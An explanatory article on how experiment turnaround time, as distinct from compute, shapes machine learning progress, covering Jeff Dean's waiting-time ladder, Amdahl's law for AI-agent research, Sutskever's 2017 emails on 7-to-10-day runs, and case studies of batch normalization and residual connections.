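# Experiment turnaround time and the pace of machine learning progress

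## What experiment turnaround time is and how it differs from compute

In machine learning research, experiment turnaround time is the calendar time from having an idea about a system to having a result clear enough to decide what to try next. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The field advances largely by trial. In *FireCaffe*, Iandola, Ashraf and colleagues (2015) argued that researchers have to run experiments because the effect of a design change is hard to predict, so long training times hold back new designs.

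Most accounts of what drives AI progress concern compute, which is the amount of calculation available to a developer, measured in arithmetic operations or chip-hours. Experiment turnaround time is the calendar time a researcher waits for an experiment's result. More chips can often shorten the wait, but a laboratory with a vast number of chips may still wait three weeks for each result. Some researchers hold that the length of this wait, more than total compute, determined when several of the field's best-known discoveries were made. Turnaround time has become more important now that AI systems do research work themselves, because an AI system can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the training run takes as long as it would for a person.

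### The stages of one experiment

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn better from a different mix of books and web pages. She writes the code that prepares the new mix. She submits the job to a cluster of chips that she shares with colleagues, and waits for her turn. The chips train the model. She then evaluates it on test questions, compares the scores with those of the old mix, and checks whether the difference could come from chance or from a mistake in the code. Only then can she choose the next idea. Turnaround time is the sum of these stages:

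turnaround time = coding + queueing + training + evaluation + analysis

Training is often the longest of them. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training searches for good values for them. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network and measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works backwards to calculate which way each weight should move to reduce the error, shifts all the weights slightly that way, and repeats the process with the next batch. A long run makes many thousands of these updates. Many chips can share the work within one update, but the updates must happen in sequence because each starts from the weights the previous one produced.

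Stages other than the run can also take up most of the turnaround time. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about their own projects. One reported a standing backlog of experiments waiting for compute, a delay that comes before the run starts. For small experiments, the time to write the code is usually the constraint. The interviewees also counted conceptual mistakes as bugs. A researcher may misunderstand her own question, run the experiment correctly, and see only from the results that the question was misguided. The turnaround time then continues past the end of the run, because she still has no result to act on.

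### Jeff Dean's ladder of waiting times

Jeff Dean, who led the Google Brain research team, gave the best-known description of how waiting for results changes researchers' work. His 2016 slides, *Large-Scale Deep Learning With TensorFlow*, sorted experiments into four classes by turnaround time. The right-hand column below adds a calculation of how many experiments fit into a year if each one starts when the previous one ends.

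| Turnaround time | Dean's description | Experiments in sequence per year |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes or hours | Interactive research, "instant gratification" | More than 365 |
| 1 to 4 days | Tolerable; many parallel experiments take the place of interactivity | About 90 to 365 |
| 1 to 4 weeks | High-value experiments only; progress stalls | 13 to 52 |
| More than a month | "Don't even try" | Fewer than 12 |

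A year later, in the talk *Jeff Dean on building intelligent systems with large scale deep learning*, Dean said science has a "very different qualitative feel" when an answer comes in minutes or hours instead of a month, because the researcher can then work out the next set of experiments. The third row of the table suggests another problem with long waits. Someone who gets thirteen attempts a year will use them on ideas that already look likely to work and leave odd ideas untested.

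The ladder is a practitioner's rule of thumb. Dean offered no measurements for it, and in the slides it introduces software that his own team had built to speed up training. He has held to it, though. He had already told a 2015 audience that nobody wants to wait more than "a few days or a week" for a result, as Iandola and colleagues reported. (Emails written at OpenAI in 2017 went further and linked breakthroughs to runs of 7 to 10 days.) In Patel's 2025 interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Dean still wanted experiments that take an hour or two, "not two weeks". Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, said his ideal was to have an idea in the morning, code it within a day and get first results within a day.

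Both men were talking about small experiments. Shazeer said in the same conversation that experiments at the largest scale are the one thing that does not speed up. Dean's way around this is to test perhaps 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full size and enlarge only the promising ones. That works only when small results carry over to large models, which they sometimes don't. One of Forethought's interviewees said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, helps large language models but might have done nothing for the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A quick test on a small model could therefore have led a researcher to reject a method that works on large ones.

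### More experiments at once, or a shorter wait for each

In the second row of Dean's table, researchers who cannot get quick answers run many experiments in parallel instead. Throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory completes in a given period, and latency is the wait for any one of them. Compute can improve either. Dean's *Scaling Machine Learning with TensorFlow* also lists "train models faster" and "run more experiments in parallel" as separate aims.

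Suppose two laboratories each have 100 machines for ten days, and every experiment needs ten machine-days of work. Laboratory A runs all 100 experiments at once, one per machine, and gets all its results on the tenth day. Laboratory B puts ten machines on each experiment, so each run takes one day (assuming, optimistically, that ten machines are ten times as fast as one), and it gets ten results a day. Both use 1,000 machine-days to get 100 results, but A runs only one round of experiments, while B runs ten and can use earlier results to plan the last nine.

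How much that is worth depends on the problem. Suppose both laboratories want to find the largest step the weights can take at each update before training breaks down, and each run shows only whether one step size is safe. Laboratory A spreads its 100 runs evenly over the possible range and narrows the answer to 1/101 of that range. Laboratory B's first ten runs narrow it to 1/11, and the next ten divide that part by 11 again. By the second evening, after 20 runs, B has narrowed the answer to 1/121 of the range, a smaller fraction than A will reach on day ten after 100 runs. If the laboratories are instead testing 100 unrelated ideas, none of which depends on how another turned out, they know the same things on day ten, and B's only advantage is that it got some of the results earlier.

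The two problems differ in serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI research could go is about this number. A comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a forum post, describes two camps. One pictures research as a deep, narrow tree of dependent steps, and the other as a wide tree in which enough compute can get around any slow branch. Even a wide search has some depth. When Patel asked how often improvements that work separately fail to work together, Shazeer estimated about half the time. A laboratory that finds twenty good ideas in one parallel sweep therefore needs further rounds to learn which of them work together.

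Real machines trade throughput for latency less efficiently than Laboratory B does, because chips that share a run must exchange results at every update. Dean reported that one image-recognition model took 79.3 hours to train on a single GPU (the type of chip that does most training) and 2.6 hours on fifty. The fifty GPUs finished about 30 times sooner but used 130 chip-hours instead of 79.3, about 64 percent more. In 79.3 hours, they could have trained fifty models separately or about thirty in succession. Training in succession gives twenty fewer results but lets researchers learn from each one before starting the next, which seems worthwhile for a deep problem but not for a wide one. Iandola and colleagues quote Dean as saying that his team at Google sometimes optimised for turnaround time rather than for the least use of machines.

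Faster chips do not automatically shorten the wait for results. Dean (2019) observed in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* that if one chip became fast enough to solve a given problem in reasonable time, researchers would often just move on to larger problems. A laboratory's compute can therefore grow a thousandfold while its typical experiment still takes a week.

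### Amdahl's law and the limits of faster labour

Suppose that a laboratory speeds up only some of the stages, as it does when AI agents take over the coding and analysis. A formula from computer engineering, which goes back to Gene Amdahl in 1967, gives the effect on the whole. If p is the share of the total time that can go faster, and N is the factor by which it does, the overall speed-up is

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

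However large N becomes, S stays below 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, four of human work and six of training, so p is 0.4. If agents make the human work ten times faster, the four days become 0.4 days and the cycle takes 6.4 days, a 1.56-fold speed-up. Even infinitely fast agents would leave the six days of training, so extra labour cannot speed up the cycle by more than 1.67-fold.

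If the training run takes one hour instead of six days, the cycle starts at four days and one hour. The same tenfold gain in labour cuts the four days to 9.6 hours and leaves the one-hour run unchanged, so the cycle becomes about nine times faster. Identical agents therefore speed up one laboratory's cycle 1.56-fold and another's ninefold, solely because their training runs differ in length.

Similar delays occur in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the long time it takes to learn whether an algorithmic change really improved a model among the bottlenecks that benchmark results for AI agents leave out. Most of Forethought's interviewees also said the running time of experiments was the main constraint. Forethought asked its interviewees to imagine that 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, worked at their company. They expected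 this 900-fold increase in labour to make overall progress perhaps 2 to 20 times faster. If labour is treated as practically unlimited, Amdahl's formula implies that between a half and a twentieth of the cycle is fixed. This range is very wide and comes from five people whom the interviewers found through their own professional networks.

The formula also assumes that the work stays the same, but better researchers may need fewer cycles. In a forum exchange, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one participant conceded that choosing experiments very well could partly make up for running them slowly, but maintained that the slowest step can still hold up a complex process. The fixed part can also be something other than the training run. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who work with AI agents, where the part that will not speed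 up is human thought about whatever is new in a task. The paper also cites John Gustafson's 1988 counterpoint that extra workers can take on more problems in the same time instead of finishing one problem sooner. In the ten-day cycle, agents could prepare other experiments during the six days of training, which would raise throughput without changing latency, provided that there are chips to run those experiments.

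In August 2026 Dean left Google and co-founded Discovery Loop, a company that wants to use AI agents to automate the whole cycle of proposing, running and examining experiments, beginning with machine learning. It had raised $1.2 billion by December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, and one of the first tools it built was a cluster scheduler, which decides which waiting job gets which chips. On its website, the company promises thousands of parallel experiments and, as a consequence, much shorter iteration time. But parallel runs add throughput, and iteration time falls only if agents also shorten the stages around the run or find smaller runs that answer the same question. Dean seems to want both higher throughput and shorter iteration time. He said at Stanford that many experimental cycles are still long and that AI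 could automate several of their stages as well as run many experiments at once, as Liu (2026) reported in *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*. His co-founder Quoc Le has acknowledged that models are not yet good at coming up with truly new ideas, so people will at first propose experiments alongside them.

Whether turnaround time deserves this much attention depends on three questions that arithmetic cannot answer. The first is whether short turnaround caused past discoveries or only coincided with them. Examples include batch normalization (which rescales the signals inside a network so that it trains faster) and residual connections (which let signals skip layers, so that very deep networks can be trained). The second is whether a laboratory can shorten turnaround with chips or engineering, and how much compute it loses by doing so. The third is what turnaround time limits once AI agents do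 the research. If agents reduce every human stage to minutes, most of the remaining time is spent on the runs themselves, and a line of research whose experiments take an hour could progress much faster than one whose experiments take a month.

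## OpenAI's 2017 emails: the claim that breakthroughs come from runs of 7 to 10 days

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and led its research, made strong claims about turnaround time and discovery in two emails to Musk in 2017. He had earlier helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won much of the field over to neural networks in 2012. In June he told Musk that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly", and that running many experiments in parallel was much less useful. In July he wrote that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. OpenAI (2024) published both emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post about its legal dispute with Musk.

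### Why the wait stays the same when computers get faster

Sutskever attributed the range more to human psychology than to AI. If a run takes longer than ten days, he wrote, it is "hard to keep all the state in your head". To make use of the result, a researcher has to remember what she changed, what she expected to happen, and which other explanations she had already ruled out. If her runs finish in a day, she will "just use a bigger model", and her runs will grow until they take about a week again.

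The effect is to hold the training time roughly constant. Let R be the number of operations per day that a laboratory can put into a single run, T the training time in days, and C the size of the run in operations:

C = R × T

If human habits fix T at 7 to 10 days, a computer that is ten times faster makes C ten times larger and leaves T unchanged. Researchers can still do only 36 to 52 runs in sequence per year. But they can make new discoveries, because some methods work only at a size that older computers could not have trained in ten days. Sutskever wrote that hardware "defines the surface of potential AI breakthroughs" and compared it to a particle accelerator. Physics is about more than accelerators, he argued, but physicists whose accelerator is too small can't learn how the universe works, however clever they are.

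On Sutskever's account, researchers use the extra speed to run larger experiments, and the number of rounds hardly changes. This differs from the idea that shorter turnaround drives progress. His praise for running experiments "quickly" fits this account, because with T fixed, a faster computer and a bigger experiment both mean a higher R.

His range also seems to conflict with Dean's scale of waiting times, which puts runs of one to four weeks in the class where progress stalls. Both men could be right if researchers try out ideas in short runs and then train the final model for a week or more. In that case, 7 to 10 days is the length of a project's last run, and we can infer little from it about how long researchers waited for the dozens of earlier results.

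### How universities kept up with Google, and why that ended

Sutskever used the same reasoning to explain why university laboratories had been able to compete with Google. Until recently, he wrote, a large cluster could run more experiments but could not run a single large experiment any faster.

Suppose software can use at most one eight-GPU machine for a single run, which gives 1,920 GPU-hours in ten days. A university with one such machine can then run experiments as large as Google's. Sutskever estimated that the Google Brain team had around 100,000 GPUs, enough to run 12,500 of these experiments at once. If most progress comes from large experiments, Google's advantage over the university is much smaller than 12,500 to 1.

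Now suppose engineers find a way to use 800 GPUs on one run without losing efficiency. In ten days the run uses 192,000 GPU-hours, which would take the university's machine 1,000 days. Sutskever thought this change had just happened. He cited evidence including a Facebook result with 256 GPUs, and estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

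He somewhat overstated how sudden the change was. Google had already spread single runs over fifty GPUs, as Dean's figures show. Few universities could put that many GPUs on one run, so Google's advantage in large single runs had probably begun to grow before 2017.

Sutskever took a recent example from OpenAI's own work. The company was training a program to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight each other. Each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even for a simplified game of one player against one. He expected to run fewer experiments to win the full game, but each would be at least ten times larger.

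### A generalization made in a request for money

Sutskever didn't list the breakthroughs or their training times, or explain how he arrived at 95 percent, which is probably a figure of speech. He had worked at both Google and OpenAI, so he was well placed to notice a pattern, but he was also asking for money. In July he wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for the hardware and $5 million to $6 million to run it over the next year.

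Musk was then OpenAI's biggest financial backer, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had put in about $38 million by May 2017, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, so the new GPUs would have cost nearly half of what he had given so far. A research leader asking for hardware that expensive has a strong reason to argue that the size of a single run decides who makes discoveries. Musk seems to have accepted the argument. The morning after the June email, he asked for the cheapest way to make sure compute was not a constraint. In July, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, noted after a meeting that Musk had told them to do what they needed to do about GPUs.

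In February 2016, Sutskever had considered ideas more important than computing power. In an exchange partly about hiring, Musk wrote that he was surprised how long the field was taking to "figure out concepts". Sutskever answered that AI was out of reach because key ideas were missing, and that top people produce such ideas. He thought massive clusters were well worth having, but that they "play a less important role". He added that computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell. Seventeen months later, he thought slow computers might explain every past failure to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a person can).

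He may have had good reasons to change his mind. The Dota project needed far more compute than OpenAI had expected, and large single runs had become practical. But he had not changed his mind completely. The July email still listed several missing ideas and described OpenAI as "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". He wanted to grow the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. It is hard to see why OpenAI would need so many more people to try out ideas if 95 percent of its progress came from the speed of large runs.

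Even if every breakthrough came from a run of 7 to 10 days, that alone would not show that runs of this length are more likely to produce one. Sutskever says researchers enlarge their models until each run takes about a week. If so, failed ideas are also tested in runs of about a week, and breakthroughs would fall in the same range even if run length had no effect. Showing an effect would require comparing the success rate of week-long experiments with that of shorter and longer ones, and Sutskever gave no figures for failures.

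Some breakthroughs also came from shorter runs. On the day of the June email, researchers at Google published the transformer, whose larger version had trained in three and a half days. AlexNet took five to six days. The differences are small for a rule of thumb, but they count against the word "consistently".

OpenAI selected and released the emails while defending itself against Musk's claim that it had betrayed its founding purpose, and it presented the July email as evidence that AGI would require billions of dollars. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The selection may therefore make compute look more central to OpenAI's thinking in 2017 than it was. However, OpenAI did not leave out everything that pointed the other way, since the same post includes the February 2016 email.

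### What became of the forecasts

The emails also contain predictions with dates, which give some idea of how far to trust Sutskever's confidence. For some of them, the best evidence is Patel's November 2025 interview with Sutskever, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

| Forecast in June or July 2017 | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's program wins Dota 2 at one against one | Mid-July 2017 | It beat the world's best players on 11 August 2017 |
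| OpenAI "completely" solves adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) | End of August 2017 | Researchers were still finding new attacks years later |
| Deep learning hardware becomes ten times faster every year | 2021 to 2022 | The peak speed of Nvidia's leading training chip rose about eightfold in total from 2017 to 2022 |
| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | In 2025 Sutskever told Patel that a robot that quickly learns new skills in the real world seemed "very out of reach" |
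| AI proves a long-standing conjecture and consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | AI systems have done both, but years later |
| Convincing chatbots exist | July 2020 | Nearly right: OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| Researchers find the algorithm for AGI | 2023 to 2025, at the earliest | In 2025 Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years |

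He usually predicted the direction correctly but set the date too early. The Dota forecast, which concerned a project he could watch every day, missed by only a month. His estimate that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for AGI also looks low now. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments.

Bad forecasts do not refute a claim about the past, but one of Sutskever's predictions rested directly on the 7-to-10-day rule. He wrote that history indicated researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in that time. Laboratories have since acquired far more hardware than OpenAI was asking for in 2017. Yet in 2025 Sutskever told Patel that there were "more companies than ideas", which suggests that he no longer expected researchers to find the ideas just because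 they had enough hardware.

### What Sutskever says about compute now

In the 2025 interview Sutskever divided the recent past into an age of research, from about 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. During the age of scaling, companies could reliably get better models by using more data and compute, and nearly all of them did so. He thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

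In his account, the bottlenecks on progress include ideas and the ability to carry them out, which takes compute and engineering. In the 1990s, some researchers had good ideas, but their demonstrations were too small to convince anyone. By 2025, compute was so plentiful that he doubted whether testing an idea required much more. He said that AlexNet had needed two GPUs and that no experiment in the transformer paper had used more than 64, which he guessed would equal about two GPUs from 2025.

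He was counting chips here, whereas in 2017 he had counted days. A run on two GPUs can still take a week, so the examples are compatible with the 7-to-10-day rule. They fit less well with his claim that laboratories now needed clusters 10 to 100 times larger to compete. The transformer came out just as he was making that claim, and a well-equipped university could have trained it.

Patel objected that the transformer became important only as people confirmed its value at larger and larger scales. He asked how a laboratory with fifty ideas and less compute than its rivals would know which one was the next transformer. Sutskever had by then left OpenAI and was running Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had raised $3 billion and had no product. He answered that the gap in compute was smaller than it looked, because other companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the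 rest among many projects, while SSI could concentrate on a few. He agreed that much more compute helps a company build the best system, but denied that showing a new idea works requires the largest scale.

Eight months later, in July 2026, the chip maker Nvidia invested in SSI and gave it access to enough new hardware to increase its compute tenfold. Sutskever said that SSI now had "research that is worthy of scaling up" (NVIDIA, 2026). SSI's other leader, Daniel Levy, wrote that deep learning happens when a small and very able team operates a big computer (Dina, 2026). In May, Sutskever had told a court that additional compute had changed what OpenAI could do by as much as "the difference between an ant and a cat" (*Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster*, 2026).

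Sutskever's later remarks are consistent if a moderate amount of compute is enough to find an idea and a very large amount is needed to get the full benefit from it. This claim is weaker than the one he made to Musk, and more plausible. It leaves open how large an experiment has to be before a researcher can trust its result. Sutskever relies partly on conviction to interpret results. He told Patel that a failed run may mean that the idea is wrong or only that the code has a bug, and that he uses a strong belief about how things ought to work to decide when to keep debugging. A researcher with good judgement about this may need fewer runs, whatever their length. But conviction can also keep a researcher working on a bad idea, and a critic in the forum post *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* accused him of "seat-of-the-pants theorizing" on other subjects.

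### When the researcher is an AI agent

The upper end of Sutskever's range depends on human memory and patience. An AI agent can record every change, expectation and result, reread the record when a run ends, and wait without getting bored. It could wait 30 days for a run, letting the same cluster carry out an experiment three to four times as large as one that takes 7 to 10 days, but the laboratory would get only 12 rounds a year.

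Runs much shorter than a week could also become more useful if agents prepare the experiments. When a person needs a day to plan and code the next experiment, cutting a run from three hours to one gains little. If an agent needs only ten minutes, the same cut shortens the full cycle from 190 minutes to 70. A laboratory could then use short runs when each step depends on the last, and long runs when an effect appears only in large models.

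Agents have memory problems too, however. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and poor notes will omit the same details that a person forgets. SSI reportedly wants to overcome the memory limit of existing models (גלעד, 2026, *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*). Better memory would not remove the temptation to use a bigger model, because an agent that has to produce the best possible score has the same reason as a person to use faster hardware for larger runs.

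Agents also make it easy to run many experiments at once, the use of compute that Sutskever rated so low in 2017. But his own July email included an example in its favour. Google had used about 100 times the usual amount of compute to search for a good image classifier design, a job that normally takes a lot of researchers' time. Such a search trains and compares many candidate networks, so its value comes from the number of experiments rather than the size of any one.

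A large team of agents might not search as widely. When Patel asked Sutskever what a laboratory would gain from copies of him, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because research needs people who think differently. He thought today's models are similar because companies use much the same data for pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. A thousand agents built on one model might therefore all propose nearly the same experiment. Sutskever suggested competition as a remedy, since an agent that can see what the others are trying has a reason to try something else.

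## Batch normalization and residual connections, 2012 to 2015

Batch normalization and residual connections are the standard examples when people argue that short waits for experimental results produce discoveries, though Sutskever did not say which breakthroughs he had in mind. Researchers at Google published batch normalization in February 2015, and researchers at Microsoft published residual connections that December. Both methods make it easier to train deep networks, in which a signal passes through many layers of weights.

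Batch normalization and residual connections also came out of work on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.3 million for training. AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition in 2012. Iandola and colleagues pointed out that because everyone trained on the same photographs, researchers competed mainly by inventing new network designs. An accurate design could take weeks to train on one GPU. If turnaround time sets the pace of discovery, this field should have progressed faster when training took less time.

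### How batch normalization keeps signals in range

A layer of a neural network takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies them by its weights, adds them up and passes each sum through a simple function. All the layers change at every update, so the numbers that reach the upper layers keep shifting. This can bring learning almost to a stop. Many older networks used the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

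g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 when its input is 0 but only about 0.00005 when its input is 10. Training changes each weight in proportion to the slopes along the signal's path, so once the inputs drift up to 10, the weights that produce them hardly change. Researchers limited the problem by choosing the starting weights carefully and by replacing the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which does not flatten out for positive inputs. They also kept the learning rate low, so that the weights changed only a little at each update, but this required more updates and therefore longer training runs.

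Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, built a correction for the drift into the network. Take one position in the network, and let x₁ to xₘ be the sums that a batch of m training examples produces there. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the mean: μ = (x₁ + … + xₘ) / m
2. Calculate the variance, which measures the spread: σ² = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (xₘ − μ)²) / m
3. Normalize each value: x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)
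4. Rescale it: yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its other weights, so it can restore the original scale wherever that works better.

Suppose the four values in a batch are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their variance is 5, so the normalization step turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the layer's weights then grow tenfold, the values become 20, 40, 60 and 80, but normalization gives the same four results. Growing weights therefore no longer push the signal onto the flat part of the sigmoid, and researchers can raise the learning rate without making training fail.

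Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalization on Inception, a Google network for recognising images. They counted the updates each version needed to label 72.2 percent of the test photographs correctly, the highest accuracy the original reached.

| Version of Inception | Updates to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
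| Batch normalization, 5 times the learning rate, other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Batch normalization, 30 times the learning rate, other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The best-known result is the fall from 31.0 million updates to 2.1 million, about 14 times fewer. Batch normalization alone accounts for a factor of 2.3. The rest came with the higher learning rate and several smaller changes, such as removing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. But the higher learning rate depended on batch normalization. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the learning rate fivefold without it, the network's weights grew too large for the computer to represent. They also tried the sigmoid again, and the network reached 69.8 percent accuracy with batch normalization but never did better than guessing without it.

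Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the gains from batch normalization to a steadier distribution of inputs to each layer. Later researchers repeatedly disputed that explanation, as a forum user named Joanne recalled in *A Theory in Flux Yet Still Legendary* when the two won the Test of Time Award at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The method worked even though its inventors may have been wrong about why. If they were wrong, they could not have found it through theory alone and needed to run experiments.

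### How residual connections made very deep networks trainable

Batch normalization and better starting weights let researchers begin to train networks with dozens of layers, but these often did worse than shallower ones. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by comparing networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images. The 56-layer network made more mistakes on both the training images and new images. Overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does worse on new ones, could not be the cause, because it would not increase mistakes on the training images.

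The result is odd because a deeper network should always be able to match a shallower one. Twenty of the 56 layers could be the same as those in the shallower network, and the other 36 could pass their input along unchanged, but training did not find this solution.

He and colleagues made it easy to find by adding the input of each small block of layers to the block's output:

y = x + F(x)

Here x is the signal entering the block and F(x) is what its layers calculate. With a residual connection, the layers only have to produce the difference between the block's output and its input, rather than the whole output as in an ordinary network. If the block works best by passing its input through unchanged, training can push its weights towards zero, so that F(x) = 0 and y = x. Adding x needs no extra weights and almost no extra computation, so residual networks can be compared fairly with ordinary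 ones.

On ImageNet, He and colleagues measured the percentage of photographs that each network mislabelled:

| Layers | Ordinary network | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Without residual connections, a 34-layer network was slightly less accurate than an 18-layer one. Adding them hardly changed the final error at 18 layers but made the 34-layer network clearly the more accurate of the two. Kaiming He and colleagues then trained a 152-layer network and won the 2015 ImageNet competition by combining six residual networks, or ResNets. Extra depth eventually stopped helping. A 1,202-layer network learned the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly but mislabelled 7.93 percent of new ones, against 6.43 percent for a 110-layer network. The team blamed overfitting this time.

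Batch normalization, which Google had published ten months earlier, helped He and colleagues interpret the 34-layer result. Without it, they would have found it much harder to rule out an obvious explanation for the failure of deep networks, that the signal used to correct the weights fades on its way back through the layers. All of the networks in the comparison used batch normalization, and He and colleagues checked that the signal stayed at a healthy strength. They also trained for three times as long and saw the same failure.

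Two of the four Microsoft researchers, He and Sun, had run into the problem a year earlier in *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (2014). They started with an eight-layer network that took about three days to train, and swapped layers in and out to make nine more designs that needed roughly the same amount of computation. Then they let the computation grow, adding two, four, six and eight layers to one of the designs. Its error fell from 34.5 percent to 33.9 percent with four extra layers, then rose to 34.2 percent with eight. The error on the training images also rose.

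He and Sun provide the best evidence in these papers that short turnaround matters. They wrote that tolerable training time was "a major bottleneck for experimental research", and they designed their study around it. They reported results for at least twenty networks. At three days each, twenty runs in sequence would take about two months, or somewhat longer because the deepest networks were slower. If each run had taken two to three weeks, as they did for a leading Oxford team that year, the series would have taken 40 to 60 weeks. He and Sun might then never have tried making a network deeper just to see what happened.

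### Training times of landmark networks

The Oxford team, Simonyan and Zisserman, described their networks in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). The networks became known as VGG, after the team's research group. The table compares VGG with AlexNet, the two discoveries of 2015 and the transformer from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The last column is the number of GPUs multiplied by the number of days, with no adjustment for later GPUs being faster.

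| Network | Year | Hardware | Time for one training run | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 GTX 580 GPUs | 5 to 6 days | 10 to 12 |
| VGG | 2014 | 4 Titan Black GPUs | 2 to 3 weeks | 56 to 84 |
| Inception with batch normalization | 2015 | Google's distributed computing system | No time in the paper | Unknown |
| ResNet | 2015 | 2 GPUs for CIFAR-10; ImageNet hardware unclear | No time in the paper | Unknown |
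| Transformer, base version | 2017 | 8 P100 GPUs | 12 hours | 4 |
| Transformer, large version | 2017 | 8 P100 GPUs | 3.5 days | 28 |

None of the known times falls between 7 and 10 days, and VGG took more than 10. The two most often cited discoveries have no published times, so they cannot support Sutskever's range as it stands.

Other sources give widely different training times for Inception. *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a blogger's notes that seem to come from the award talk, gives a month on CPUs in about 2015. Google also trained GoogLeNet, the original Inception network, only on CPUs, but *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) estimated that a few high-end GPUs could train it within a week. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) reports that a later reproduction of GoogLeNet took 21 days on one GPU and 23.4 hours on 32. The same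 design could therefore take a month or a day to train, depending on who trained it and on what hardware, so a breakthrough has no single training time to compare with a range.

A looser version of the claim fits the evidence better. Kaiming He and Jian Sun wrote in 2014 that recent leading models took from one week to several weeks to train, and every known time in the table is between half a day and three weeks. Sutskever and the other creators of AlexNet said that its size depended partly on how long they were willing to wait. The best model in *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018), a study of how best to train transformers, ran for eight days on eight GPUs, which is close to Sutskever's figure. But the people who trained it were tuning a design that others had already discovered.

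The length of the final training run may matter less for research than the length of the trials before it. "Attention Is All You Need", the transformer paper, compares 18 variants of the base model, with changes such as fewer layers or a different number of attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another). If each variant took about 12 hours, like the base model, one eight-GPU machine could train all 18 in nine days. At 3.5 days each, like the large model, they would take nine weeks. The team may have run these comparisons after settling on the main design, so they show what it was able to test but not how it arrived at that design.

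Long training runs seem to have limited what other teams learned. Simonyan and Zisserman could not get their deeper networks to train reliably from random starting weights, so they first trained an 11-layer network and copied some of its layers into the deeper ones. They found only after submitting the paper that a method for choosing random starting weights, published in 2010, made this step unnecessary. The Google team changed several settings in the months before the 2014 competition and continued training networks that had already finished. It then could not tell whether one of the changes, a new way of resizing images, had helped. Turnaround time as defined here ends when an experiment gives an interpretable result, which this one never did.

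### Each discovery also made later experiments faster

Batch normalization shortened the training runs that supposedly limited discovery. If the original Inception took a month to train, and each update took the same time with and without batch normalization, the run with 13.3 million updates would have taken 13 days and the one with 2.1 million about two days. These are rough estimates, because batch normalization adds some work to each update and the one-month figure is second-hand. On Dean's scale of waiting times, going from a month to two days moves an experiment from the class that nobody should attempt to the one researchers find tolerable.

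Discoveries and short runs would therefore appear together even if short runs had caused none of the discoveries. If the best laboratories in 2016 had quick experiments and many new ideas, the reason may be that they adopted batch normalization early. More likely, the influence runs both ways, and quick experiments help people find methods that make later experiments quicker.

Concern about how long training would take also led He and colleagues to change ResNet's building block for the versions with 50 or more layers. The new block shrinks the signal, does the compute-heavy calculation on the smaller version and then expands it again. As a result, the 152-layer network needs 11.3 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, compared with 19.6 billion for the 19-layer VGG network.

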